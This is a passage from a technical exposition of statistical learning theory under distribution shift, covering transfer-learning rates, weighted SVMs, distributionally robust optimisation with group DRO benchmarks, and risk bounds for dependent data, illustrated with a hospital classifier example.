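The hospital doesn't know ρ, so it cannot tell which sample gives the better classifier. It could train one classifier on each sample and compare them on further patients from the ward, but this comparison can be unreliable. Suppose the source-trained classifier has a target excess risk of 0.001, the target-trained one has 0.01, and they disagree on 20 per cent of patients because many labels are noisy. On 1,000 held-out patients, the difference between their error rates has a standard deviation of about 0.014, larger than the true difference of 0.009. The hospital will choose the worse classifier about 26 per cent of the time, and its average excess risk will be 0.0033. Even with unlimited source data and a perfect source-trained classifier, this average would still be 0.0024. The standard analysis of hold-out selection gives an even weaker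 guarantee, of order 1/√n_Q, or about 0.03.

Hold-out selection worked well for Steinwart and colleagues' SVMs because they trained each candidate on about as many patients as they used to compare the candidates. Here the source sample may be so large that 1,000 target patients are too few to confirm how good the source-trained classifier is.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure rejects source information only if the target data contradict it. Among all classifiers in the class, it keeps those whose training error on the target exceeds the lowest such error by at most

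c √(D·A) + c·A

Here D is the share of the target sample on which the classifier disagrees with ĥ_Q, the classifier with the fewest errors on that sample. A is (d/n_Q) ln(n_Q/d) + ln(1/δ)/n_Q, and c is a universal constant. The procedure then picks, from the remaining classifiers, the one with the fewest errors on the source data.

The proof has three steps.

1. The best classifier for the source has no excess risk on the target, so with high probability it passes the target test.
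2. The procedure is therefore ERM on the source over a set that contains the source's best classifier. This gives the usual source rate, and the transfer exponent converts it into the source term.
3. Every classifier that passes the test is close to ĥ_Q in target error. With the Bernstein condition for the target, this gives the target term.

Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. The procedure uses neither ρ nor the noise exponents. If the source's best classifier is wrong for the target, ρ is infinite, but step 3 still holds. However, the test is lenient at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 10, n_Q = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, A is 0.049. Even if c were only 1, the test could reject a classifier only if it disagreed with ĥ_Q on more than 13 per cent of the target sample.

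This procedure takes the class as given. Choosing the class as well is harder, partly because ρ depends on it. If the hospital in the thinning example allowed only thresholds that are multiples of 5, no threshold could be wrong by a small amount, and ρ would fall from 2 to 1. In the preprint *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) credit Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) with identifying gaps, in model selection under transfer, between the rates an oracle can reach and those possible for a learner that has to select from the data.

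*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026, also a preprint) gives a related limit for linear regression. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets whose relation to the outcome may be the same in source and target. For skin cancer, one set might contain only causes of the disease, while another adds a symptom that may behave differently in the new population. The learner fits one predictor per set on the source data and uses target data to choose among them. With M candidates, it can match the best one if the others are worse by at least about (ln M)/n_Q, provided the source sample is large and the inputs do not shift too much. Simple cross-validation may require a difference of order 1/√n_Q. If two candidates differ by less than about 1/n_Q, no method can reliably benefit from the better one, even with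 infinite source data.

### Nearest neighbours and local coverage

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, give a version for nonparametric classification. They assume covariate shift and compare how much probability the two distributions give to small balls. Their exponent γ is the smallest number for which

P(ball) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(ball)

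for every ball of radius r around a target input, where distances are scaled so that r is at most 1. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. In the thinning example γ = 1, and if the target inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the source inputs, γ is the difference in dimensions.

Suppose η has smoothness s ≤ 1, the target inputs have k dimensions and a margin exponent of α, and no part of the region where they occur has very low density. The best possible excess risk over the Bayes classifier is then of order N^(−s(1+α)/(2s+k)), where

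N = n_Q + n_P^((2s+k)/(2s+k+γ))

For k = 2 and s = 1, a million source examples count as 63,000 target examples if γ = 1, 10,000 if γ = 2, and 100 if γ = 8. The last figure matches Wang, Deb and Mukherjee's regression result for a two-dimensional surface in ten dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the combined sample attains the rate behind these figures. When αs ≤ k, a matching lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled data cannot improve the rate.

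Kpotufe and Martinet also describe a method that doesn't require the value of γ. It obtains labels only for target inputs with too few labelled examples nearby, and it matches the best rate up to logarithmic factors.

### Local votes in a weighted mixture

Many practitioners train one classifier on both samples and give each sample a weight. Chen and Feng analyse this approach for the SVM. With labels −1 and +1 and a source weight u between 0 and 1, it minimises

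λ‖f‖² + (1 − u) · (average hinge loss on the target) + u · (average hinge loss on the source)

The weight u applies to the source as a whole, unlike the density-ratio weights, which vary from patient to patient. As both samples grow, the SVM learns to classify a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − u and from P with probability u. This mixture may have a different Bayes classifier from the target.

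Chen and Feng define the local vote of a distribution at an input x as its density there times 2η(x) − 1. The sign of the vote gives the more probable label, and its size reflects both how often x occurs and how strongly the distribution favours that label. The mixture's vote is the weighted average of the two. If the target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3, it is

0.2(1 − u) − 0.3u = 0.2 − 0.5u

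The mixture therefore gives the target's label only if u is below 0.4. When the source and target votes have opposite signs, the label flips at u = 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the source vote's size to the target vote's. A source with a small total weight can still determine the label at readings where it is dense. For example, if u = 1/3 and the votes have opposite signs and differ in size only because of density, the mixture gives the source's label wherever the source's density is more than twice the target's.

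Pooling all patients with equal weight is risky when the source is large. With 50 target and 1,000 source patients, u is 0.952, and the label flips at every reading where the source vote opposes the target vote and is more than a twentieth as large. The pooled classifier may be worse for the ward than one trained on the 50 target patients alone, which is called negative transfer. A lower u prevents some flips but also reduces the source's influence at readings where it would help.

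### From mixture error to target error

Even where the best label is the same under the mixture and the target, the same mistake can add a different amount of excess loss under each. In the table, each of the three patient groups makes up the same share of both populations, so we can compare values of 2η − 1 directly. The source weight is 1/2. An SVM score clipped to [−1, 1] can differ from the best score by at most 2, so the largest excess hinge loss in a group is 2 × share × |2η − 1|.

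| Group | Share | 2η − 1, target | 2η − 1, source | 2η − 1, mixture | Largest target excess | Its cost in mixture excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Suppose an SVM's excess hinge loss on the mixture is at most 0.02. Its target excess is largest when its mistakes add the least mixture excess for each unit of target excess. The label in group C has flipped, so even a classifier that is perfect for the mixture is wrong there and has a target excess of 0.08. In group B, each unit of mixture excess allows four units of target excess, so a mixture excess of 0.02 adds another 0.08, for a total of 0.16. Once the classifier gets all of group B wrong, at a mixture excess of 0.06, further mistakes can only be in group A, where the two excesses are equal.

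Chen and Feng prove that this procedure gives the exact curve for any pair of distributions and any u below 1. The curve starts at the target excess from the flipped and tied labels, rises most steeply where the mixture's vote is smallest relative to the target's, and levels off when every prediction is wrong. For each point on the curve, some classifier attains it, so the mixture excess alone cannot give a better target guarantee. If the votes nearly cancel for some patients, the initial slope can be infinite. The curve may then rise like the mixture excess raised to a power below 1, which slows the rate on the target.

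Lowering u to 1/4 restores the correct label in group C and reduces the bound at a mixture excess of 0.02 from 0.16 to 0.08. But the SVM may no longer reach a mixture excess of 0.02, because the source now contributes less to the training objective. The hospital cannot calculate the curve, because the curve depends on both distributions, which are unknown.

### The oracle inequality for the weighted SVM

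The second part of Chen and Feng's guarantee bounds the mixture excess. Both samples enter through an effective sample size,

N = min { n_Q/(1 − u), n_P/u }

For 50 target and 1,000 source patients, N is 75 at u = 1/3, 100 at u = 1/2, and 1,050 when all patients have equal weight. With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−τ), the mixture excess of the clipped SVM is at most

6 · [ λ‖f₀‖² + mixture excess of f₀ ] + 3r

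Here f₀ is any function that the kernel generates, and r solves a bound that itself depends on r, like those used for fast rates. The value of r must exceed 216 times each of four quantities: a local complexity, (Vτ/N)^(1/(2−β)), a term that is at least 2τ/N, and the lowest regularised excess achievable with the kernel. β and V are the exponent and constant in the mixture's Bernstein condition. Reading the resulting bound off the curve gives the guarantee for the target.

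A source with more predictable labels can speed up learning by raising the margin exponent β. If 55 per cent of target patients and 80 per cent of source patients with a given reading have label +1, then 67.5 per cent of an equal mixture do, so the more likely label is easier to identify. In one of Chen and Feng's examples, such a source raises β from 1 to 2, and the term that depends on β improves from order N^(−2/3) to N^(−3/4).

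As with earlier SVM bounds, the constants are large. For τ = 4, the third quantity alone adds 5,184/N to the bound. The excess hinge loss of a clipped score is at most 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless N is above about 2,600.

The best weight must balance the learning bound against the curve. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both populations, and 2η − 1 is x/4 for the target and −x/8 for the source. The target excess can then be up to 1/(1 − 1.5u) times the mixture excess. Raising u from 1/3 to 1/2 increases N only from 75 to 100 but doubles this multiplier from 2 to 4. At u = 2/3, both labels are equally likely at every input in the mixture, and above that the mixture's Bayes classifier predicts the opposite of the target's. If 2η − 1 is instead 3x/4 for the source, the multiplier at u = 1/2 is only 1/2. At that weight, a mixture excess of 0.05 guarantees a target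 excess of at most 0.025 with the second source and 0.20 with the first, although both mixtures have the same Bayes classifier as the target.

### What unlimited source data cannot settle

Without an assumption about how source and target are related, source data cannot improve the worst-case rate. Chen and Feng prove this for a nonparametric class with a smooth η and a margin condition, where the rate is the same as with n_Q target examples alone, however large n_P is.

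They then study a class in which the relation is only partly known. Inputs lie in a ball with at least two dimensions, and both populations have the same input distribution. In each population, 2η − 1 is positive on one side of a flat boundary through the centre and negative on the other. Its size grows with distance from the boundary, apart from a factor that depends only on distance from the centre. Chen and Feng split the source's signal into a part along the target's direction, with strength a, and a sideways part of size at most τ, which they call the tilt. For a fixed number of dimensions and a ≥ 0, the minimax excess risk over the Bayes classifier is, up to constants,

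1 / [ n_Q + a²/(1/n_P + τ²) ]

The second term in the brackets is the number of target examples equivalent to the source data. The table gives this number for a = 1.

| Tilt | 10,000 source examples | 1 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

A tilt of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of less than 6 degrees, but it limits the source data's value to that of 100 target examples. With unlimited source data, the hospital would know the source's boundary exactly, but the target's boundary could still be rotated to either side. Both possibilities produce identical source data, so only target data can distinguish them. Under Hanneke and Kpotufe's assumption of a finite transfer exponent, by contrast, unlimited source data would reduce the excess risk to zero.

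If the hospital knew a and τ, a single well-chosen weight would attain this rate. With a million source examples, 1,000 target examples, a = 1 and τ = 0.1, that weight is u = 0.09. Weighting all patients equally would give u = 0.999.

### A check against a bad source

Chen and Feng also give a procedure that doesn't need a or τ. It divides the target sample into four parts and the source sample into two.

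1. One part of each sample provides an estimate of the strength a. If the estimate is not clearly positive, the procedure rejects the source.
2. Another part of each sample trains an SVM, with the estimated strength determining the source weight.
3. A third part of the target sample gives a rough estimate of the target boundary. Outside a band around this boundary, the SVM from step 2 must predict the same labels as the estimate.
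4. If the SVM fails this check, or if the procedure has rejected the source, it returns a second SVM, trained only on the last part of the target sample.

The band's width is of order √(ln(n_P + n_Q)/n_Q), so a classifier that passes can be wrong only near the boundary. Few patients are that close, and mistakes on them add little excess risk because both labels are almost equally likely. The excess risk is therefore of order ln(n_P + n_Q)/n_Q. This bound holds for any independent source, even one with deliberately misleading labels. When the source is useful, the procedure attains the minimax rate up to the same logarithmic factor, and without that factor if the tilt is zero.

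Because of the logarithmic factor, the procedure can do noticeably worse than training on the target sample alone. In the example with a million source examples and a tilt of 0.1, it chooses a weight close to 1 because it estimates strength and not tilt. The resulting SVM has an excess risk of up to about 0.01, ignoring constants, while the target sample alone would give about 0.001. The check does not prevent this because it tolerates errors of about 0.015. It is an open question whether any procedure can avoid the logarithmic factor.

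The check is also impractical as described, because it tests the classifier on a grid with spacing (n_P + n_Q)^(−3). With 1,050 patients and two inputs, this grid has more than 10^18 points. Chen and Feng offer the check as a proof that the rate is attainable, and use ordinary cross-validation in their experiments.

### Simulations with rotated spirals

The experiments use two input variables, with patients scattered around two interlocking spiral arms. The label depends on which arm is closer, with more noise near the boundary. Every run has 50 target examples, and Chen and Feng vary one property of the source at a time. In the first series, the source has the same distribution as the target, and its size ranges from 10 to 1,600 examples. In the other two, the source has 1,000 examples, and they vary either the predictability of its labels or the angle of its boundary, from 0 to 180 degrees.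 They repeat each setting 1,000 times and measure risk on 20,000 inputs.

The four methods compared are training on the target data alone, pooling all examples equally, giving the source and target samples the same total weight, and choosing among 14 weights by cross-validation on the target data. The cross-validated method uses the source data only if doing so lowers the average held-out hinge loss by more than 0.01.

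When the two distributions were identical, pooling was almost as good as the best weight in each run. Cross-validation was much better than using the target alone, but worse than pooling with the largest sources. This fits the earlier argument that a small target sample is not enough to confirm how good a large source is.

Rotating the source's boundary reversed the ranking. With equal total weights, the SVM became worse than target-only training somewhere between 60 and 90 degrees, although it could still be accurate on the mixture. At 90 degrees, pooling repeatedly predicted the wrong label over large areas. Chen and Feng trained 100 further classifiers at 135 degrees. With equal weights, the opposing source and target labels nearly cancelled out, and the predictions in those areas changed from one sample to the next. Pooling let the source dominate, and the predictions there were consistently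 wrong. Cross-validation gave the source no weight in all 100 runs.

The SVMs all used the same kernel width and λ, which Chen and Feng had tuned with identical source and target distributions. The results therefore isolate the effect of the weight and do not show how the methods compare when the user tunes each separately.

### Reversed source labels

A source can be informative even if its labels are usually the opposite of the target's. Suppose one label is more probable for every patient in the target ward, the hospital doesn't know which, and at least 95 per cent of source patients have the other label. A learner that knows about the reversal can predict the opposite of the source's majority label. In the class that Chen and Feng study, this learner's excess risk is at most (5/8) · 0.19^(n_P/2), where n_P is the number of source patients.

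An SVM that keeps the original labels and uses only non-negative weights cannot always do this. It may choose the weights after seeing the data, and could even discard every patient who doesn't have the label it wants to predict. But if all recorded patients, in both samples, have the wrong label, every exact fit with a Gaussian kernel predicts that label everywhere. Its worst-case excess risk is therefore at least

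(1/2) · (1/4)^(n_Q) · (19/20)^(n_P)

With 5 target and 50 source patients, this is about 0.00004, while reversing the labels gives a risk below 10^(−18). Whenever n_Q is at most half of n_P, the ratio of the two risks grows exponentially with n_P, and no choice of weights, kernel width or λ removes the gap. But both risks soon become negligible. With 50 target and 1,000 source patients, the lower bound for the SVM is below 10^(−52), so the theorem is no reason to expect a practical loss at that size.

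## Guarantees for the worst distribution in a chosen set

Reweighting requires unlabelled readings from the new ward, and combining samples requires labels as well. A hospital that has neither can still decide which distributions it considers possible, and look for a classifier that does acceptably well on all of them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the classifier h that minimises

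the largest R_Q(h) over all distributions Q in a set U

The hospital chooses a set U of distributions, typically all those within a stated distance of the training data. If the ward's distribution is in U, the classifier's risk on the ward is at most its largest risk on any distribution in U.

### Three kinds of set

One way to build U is to include every population that can be made by reweighting the source population within a chosen limit. Each combination of reading and label gets a weight, and the weights must average 1 over the source. Bounded reweighting caps every weight. With a cap of 10, any tenth of the source population could become the whole target population. An f-divergence ball instead limits the average of a convex function of the weights, such as w ln w for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or (w − 1)² for the Pearson divergence. The weights are density ratios between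 target and source, but neither method requires knowing them. Because the weights may depend on the label, U can contain covariate, label and concept shifts, but it cannot contain populations with readings that never occur in the source.

A Wasserstein ball allows new readings if they are close to old ones. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average change to patients' data that turns one into the other. If every reading in the ward is half a point lower than before, the distance is 0.5.

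The hospital can also divide its patients into known groups and let U contain every mixture of them. The target may then contain the groups in any proportions, but the distribution within each group must stay the same. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests they had, since the proportions of these groups can change with clinical practice. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it never exceeds the largest of them. DRO over mixtures, called group DRO, therefore minimises the largest group risk.

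### Why reweighting can lead back to ERM

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of source patients and weights are capped at 10. The adversary gives each mislabelled patient a weight of 10, so these patients make up 50 per cent of the reweighted population. This means the classifier is wrong half the time in some tenth of the source population. In general, the worst-case error is 10 · R_P(h), up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and DRO chooses the same classifier as ERM. If every classifier has an average error of 10 per cent or more, the worst-case error is 1 for all of them and DRO cannot distinguish between them.

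Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the same for f-divergence balls. When the loss only counts errors, the largest risk over the ball depends on h only through R_P(h), and it rises with R_P(h) until it reaches 1. This is because the loss treats all misclassified patients alike and f is convex, so the adversary does best to give all of them one weight and everybody else another. With the KL limit of 0.5 used in their experiments, a classifier with an average error of 5 per cent under P has a worst-case error of about 38 per cent.

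The guarantee can still be useful, because it gives the hospital a valid bound without requiring it to know the kind of shift. In the earlier tables for covariate, label and concept shift, no combination of reading and label became more than 2.5 times as common, so a cap of 2.5 covers all three wards. Multiplying the classifier's source risk of 0.16 by 2.5 gives a guarantee of 0.40, and its actual risk was at most 0.25 in every ward. However, the hospital does not get a better classifier. Under the concept shift, predicting 0 for everybody would have been better, but DRO would not select that rule because its source risk is 0.20 and its worst-case risk is 0.50.

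A convex loss, such as the hinge loss, lets the adversary distinguish between mislabelled patients. Hu and colleagues show, however, that if the class contains every function, then for common classification losses some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the source's Bayes classifier. They also show that for restricted classes with convex losses and linear models, the robust solution also solves ordinary ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as patients with wrongly recorded labels.

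### How groups and Wasserstein balls avoid this

With groups, the adversary must give every patient in a group the same weight, so it cannot single out the errors within a group. The first section's two classifiers both have a risk of 0.05, but one is wrong about exactly the patients with chronic lung disease, while the other's errors are spread evenly. Reweighting individual patients with a cap of 10 gives both a worst-case risk of 0.50. If the hospital groups patients by whether they have the disease, the worst-group risk is 1 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second. Group DRO would choose a classifier with a risk of 0.06 in both groups over the first one, whereas ERM would choose the first.

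Hu and colleagues also limit how far the group proportions can move. If the limit is a small Pearson divergence δ, the largest risk is

R_P(h) + √δ · (standard deviation of the group risks)

With δ = 0.5, this is 0.20 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second. The experiments used linear models on eight datasets, with each label treated as a group and a KL limit of 0.5. On the Adult dataset, ERM had an average error of 15.3 per cent and a worst-case error of 30.4 per cent over the permitted label frequencies. Unrestricted reweighting gave 15.4 and 30.4 per cent, while reweighting by group gave 18.7 and 19.1 per cent. Group reweighting lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, but it usually raised the average error.

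A Wasserstein ball limits how far the adversary can move the data on average. Suppose half of the source patients have a reading of 88 and label 1, and the other half have a reading of 96 and label 0. Thresholds of 89 and 92 both make no errors, so ERM may select either. If the adversary can change readings by 0.1 on average, it can move a tenth of all patients from 88 to 89, where the threshold of 89 mislabels them. Causing errors at 92 requires moving patients by four points, so the adversary can affect only 2.5 per cent of them. DRO therefore selects 92, the midpoint between the two readings. According to Hu and colleagues, Wasserstein sets can also protect classifiers against small deliberate changes to individual inputs.

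### The price of coverage

For known groups, the finite-class argument only needs an additional union bound over the groups. With M classifiers, G groups and n_g patients in group g, the gap between training error and risk in group g is at most

√( ln(2GM/δ) / (2n_g) )

for all classifiers and groups simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, this is 0.024 for 9,500 patients without lung disease and 0.106 for 500 patients with it. The guarantee covers every mixture of the two groups, but it can be imprecise if one group is small. Under bounded reweighting, sampling error grows with the cap. A gap of 0.023 in the average error becomes 0.23 with a cap of 10.

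Many existing guarantees for Wasserstein balls let the radius shrink as n grows, so they protect against overfitting but not against a shift of fixed size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) instead bounds the excess loss on the actual target, compared with the best decision for that target. It also analyses robust satisficing, in which the user chooses a tolerance ε instead of a radius. The method accepts a training loss up to ε above the lowest possible. It then finds the decision with the smallest k such that, under any distribution, the expected loss exceeds this accepted level by at most k times that distribution's distance from the training data.

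Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the source and target are a distance Δ apart. The bounds then contain these terms:

| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | LΔ | none |
| DRO with radius r | L · max(Δ − r, 0) | largest rise, within the ball, in the loss of the source's best decision |
| Robust satisficing | kΔ, where k ≤ L | ε |

Each bound also includes the difference between the lowest possible losses on source and target, plus a sampling error of order 1/√n. A larger radius r reduces the first term in DRO's bound but increases the second. If r is at most Δ, DRO's total bound is lower than ERM's only if the source-optimal decision's loss rises by less than Lr within the ball.

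In one of Li and colleagues' examples, DRO with any radius below 1 makes the same decision as ERM, so it does no better under shift. The decision x is between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in the source. Both methods choose x = 1. If z is always 3 in the target, they have a loss of 2, although x = 1/3 would have no loss. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4 and has a loss of 0.2 in the target. Without shift, its loss is 0.6, while ERM and DRO have none.

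The sampling error is of order 1/√n, which improves on an earlier bound for robust satisficing of order n^(−1/m) for data with m > 2 measurements. For m = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the new rate gives 0.01 and the earlier one 0.40. However, the constants are large. If some decision's loss ranges from 0 to 1, one term in the DRO bound is at least 72/√n, or 0.72 for 10,000 patients. The theorems cover the logistic loss but do not apply directly to the error rate, because an error count jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite L.

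### Choosing a radius from partial knowledge

Li and colleagues consider two situations in which the user knows something about the shift. In the first, the user knows its size but not its direction. Setting r = Δ removes the shift term from DRO's bound. For robust satisficing, they set the accepted loss to the ERM decision's worst loss within the same ball. The robustness terms in the two bounds are then about equal, but the bound for robust satisficing still includes the shift term kΔ, so DRO's bound is lower.

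In the second situation, the user knows the direction of the shift and guesses its size, which determines a hypothetical target. DRO's radius is the distance to this target, and robust satisficing's accepted loss is the ERM decision's loss there. If the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance (half of it when k = L/2), robust satisficing has the lower bound, apart from sampling error. If the guess is at least as large as the true shift, DRO has no cost of the shift but may have a much larger cost of robustness, so either bound may be lower.

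The experiments concern inventory decisions, not classifiers. In one, a shop stocks two products, each with a mean demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Over 500 shifts of known size in random directions, DRO generally had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. Li and colleagues then fixed the true shift at 16 units and tried guesses of its size from a third to four times the true value. If demand rose mainly for product 2 and the guess was far too low, both robust methods could improve on ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. If demand rose mainly for product 1, robust satisficing became much worse than ERM as the guess grew, because the robust methods tend to protect against shortages of product 2.

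In these tests, the sets contained only Gaussian distributions with different means. With an unrestricted Wasserstein ball, DRO for this loss reduces to ERM, much as it does for reweighting and classification errors.

A second experiment had ten stores with a mean demand of 20 each, and emergency orders cost 30 per unit. The true shift had size 4, or about 1.3 extra units per store if spread evenly. When the guessed size was far too low, robust satisficing cost less than DRO. When the guess was too high and ordinary orders cost 5 per unit, DRO ordered far too much stock and did much worse than ERM. When ordinary orders cost 20, DRO could do better than robust satisficing.

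### Group DRO and simpler baselines

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In their Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained by ERM correctly classified 97.3 per cent of test images but only 60.0 per cent of those in the worst group.

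Group DRO alone raised the worst-group accuracy to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1 per cent on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Group DRO and ERM both fitted nearly every training image. A network with zero training loss in every group minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, so the two objectives again have the same solution. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a much stronger penalty on the weights to prevent the networks from fitting the data perfectly. Group DRO then reached 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on CelebA, while ERM reached only 21.3 and 37.8 per cent. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, to allow for the larger generalisation gap in small groups, raised group DRO's figures to 90.5 and 87.8 per cent.

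Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with methods that only balance the groups, tuning each method on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments.

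| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, ERM scored far higher than the tuned ERM of Sagawa and colleagues, which reached 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.8 on CelebA, so much of group DRO's apparent advantage there depended on the baseline. Discarding data worked well on Waterbirds even though it left only 224 training images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing in this way can help an SVM when the data have heavy tails.

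Group labels mattered most for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned the methods on average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's average fell by 14.9 points and the average for discarding data fell by 10.4 points.

More recent results are also mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that standard DRO lowered the average group loss of a fine-tuned model but also lowered its F1 score, a measure of correct predictions, by 2.11 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that do not use group labels on five tabular datasets. The average worst-case score was 44.7 for a network trained by ERM and 46.0 for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. DRO scored 45.6 with bounded reweighting, 47.8 with a Pearson-type divergence and 43.2 with KL. All three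 versions of DRO had lower mean scores than ERM. Hu and colleagues' theorems would lead us to expect such small and inconsistent gains.

### The set as a guess

The main objection to DRO is that the hospital has to guess U. The set may not contain the target if it is too small, and if it is too large, the learner prepares for distributions that will never occur. Sagawa and colleagues make the second criticism of general divergence balls. Defining U by groups requires the right attributes, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group labels are often missing in practice.

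The guarantee can fail even when groups are recorded correctly, because the error rate within a group can change. Suppose the hospital groups patients by low and high readings. In the concept-shift table, the classifier's source error rates are 40 per cent for low readings and 10 per cent for high readings, so the guarantee is 0.40. The new ward's oxygen treatment raises the error rate for low readings to 75 per cent. If half the ward's patients have low readings, the risk is 0.425, which exceeds the guarantee.

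The reply is that every guarantee under distribution shift needs an assumption about the target, and DRO at least requires the user to state it. Hu and colleagues recommend using knowledge about how the data arose, such as by grouping patients by when and where the hospital recorded them. The guess does not always have to be exact. If the target is just outside the Wasserstein ball, Li and colleagues' bound increases by only L times the target's distance from the ball, and Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that group DRO can still work when the groups are somewhat wrong. This reply is more convincing for groups based on a known problem, such as a disease that makes low readings normal, than for a radius that the hospital has no data to set.

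## Data that arrive in sequence: dependence, drift and adversarial choice

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses a single change in distribution between training and use. Hospital records, however, arrive in order, and consecutive records may describe the same patients. The distribution may also keep changing, and someone may choose the next case in response to the classifier's earlier predictions.

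### Dependent records from a stable distribution

Suppose the hospital records the patient in one bed every hour. With probability 0.9, the same patient is still there and the record repeats the previous one. Otherwise, a new patient, drawn independently from P, has taken the bed. Every record has distribution P, so a fixed classifier's training error still equals its risk on average. But 10,000 hourly records describe only about 1,000 patients. Because some patients stay much longer than others, the training error varies as much as it would with about 526 independent records.

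A sequence is mixing if records far apart in time are nearly independent. Roy, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu (2021), in *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure this dependence with the standard β-mixing coefficient, written here as m(a) to distinguish it from the Bernstein exponent. It is the largest amount, averaged over possible pasts, by which knowing all records up to some hour can change the probability of an event at least a hours later. In the example, the past is informative only if the same patient is still in the bed, so m(a) is at most 0.9^a, a bound of 0.35 after ten hours and 0.00003 after 100.

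The blocking argument turns mixing into a guarantee for a class of M classifiers.

1. Cut the n records into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, and look only at the odd-numbered blocks. At least a hours separate each of these blocks from the next.
2. Replace these μ blocks with independent ones that have the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1) m(a).
3. A classifier's error rate within a block is a number from 0 to 1 whose average is R_P(h). Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply, with μ in place of n.
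4. Do the same for the even-numbered blocks. If both halves of the data give accurate error rates, so does the whole sample.

The probability that some classifier's training error differs from its risk by more than ε is then at most

4M exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1) m(a)

With 10,000 records and a = 100, μ is only 50. For 1,000 thresholds and a failure probability of 0.05, the gap is 0.34, compared with 0.023 for independent patients. Shorter blocks would increase μ, but they would also increase the second term, which is already above 1 at a = 50.

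The effective sample size in this argument is the number of blocks, μ = n/(2a). *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) describes Mohri and Rostamizadeh's version for infinite classes, and lists as a drawback that m(a) is often unknown and hard to estimate from the data. The effective sample size is smaller when dependence fades slowly. The preprint *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) gives an effective sample size of n^((z−4)/(z+2)) if m(a) is at most a^(−z) for some z above 4. For z = 10, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of 100.

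Discarding data can improve the bound. *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026), a preprint, transfers i.i.d. guarantees to a spaced sample, which contains only every a-th record. Keeping every 100th record leaves 100 nearly independent ones, and the finite-class formula then gives a gap of 0.23. The blocking proof gives a larger gap, 0.34, because it does not exploit averaging within a block.

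### When slow mixing affects only the smaller terms

Hoeffding's inequality causes much of this loss, because it allows for the possibility that each block contains a single patient. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, apply Bernstein's inequality to the block totals instead. If blocks of length k are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ a fixed classifier's risk exceeds its training error by at most

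2 √( V ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4k ln(1/δ) / (3n)

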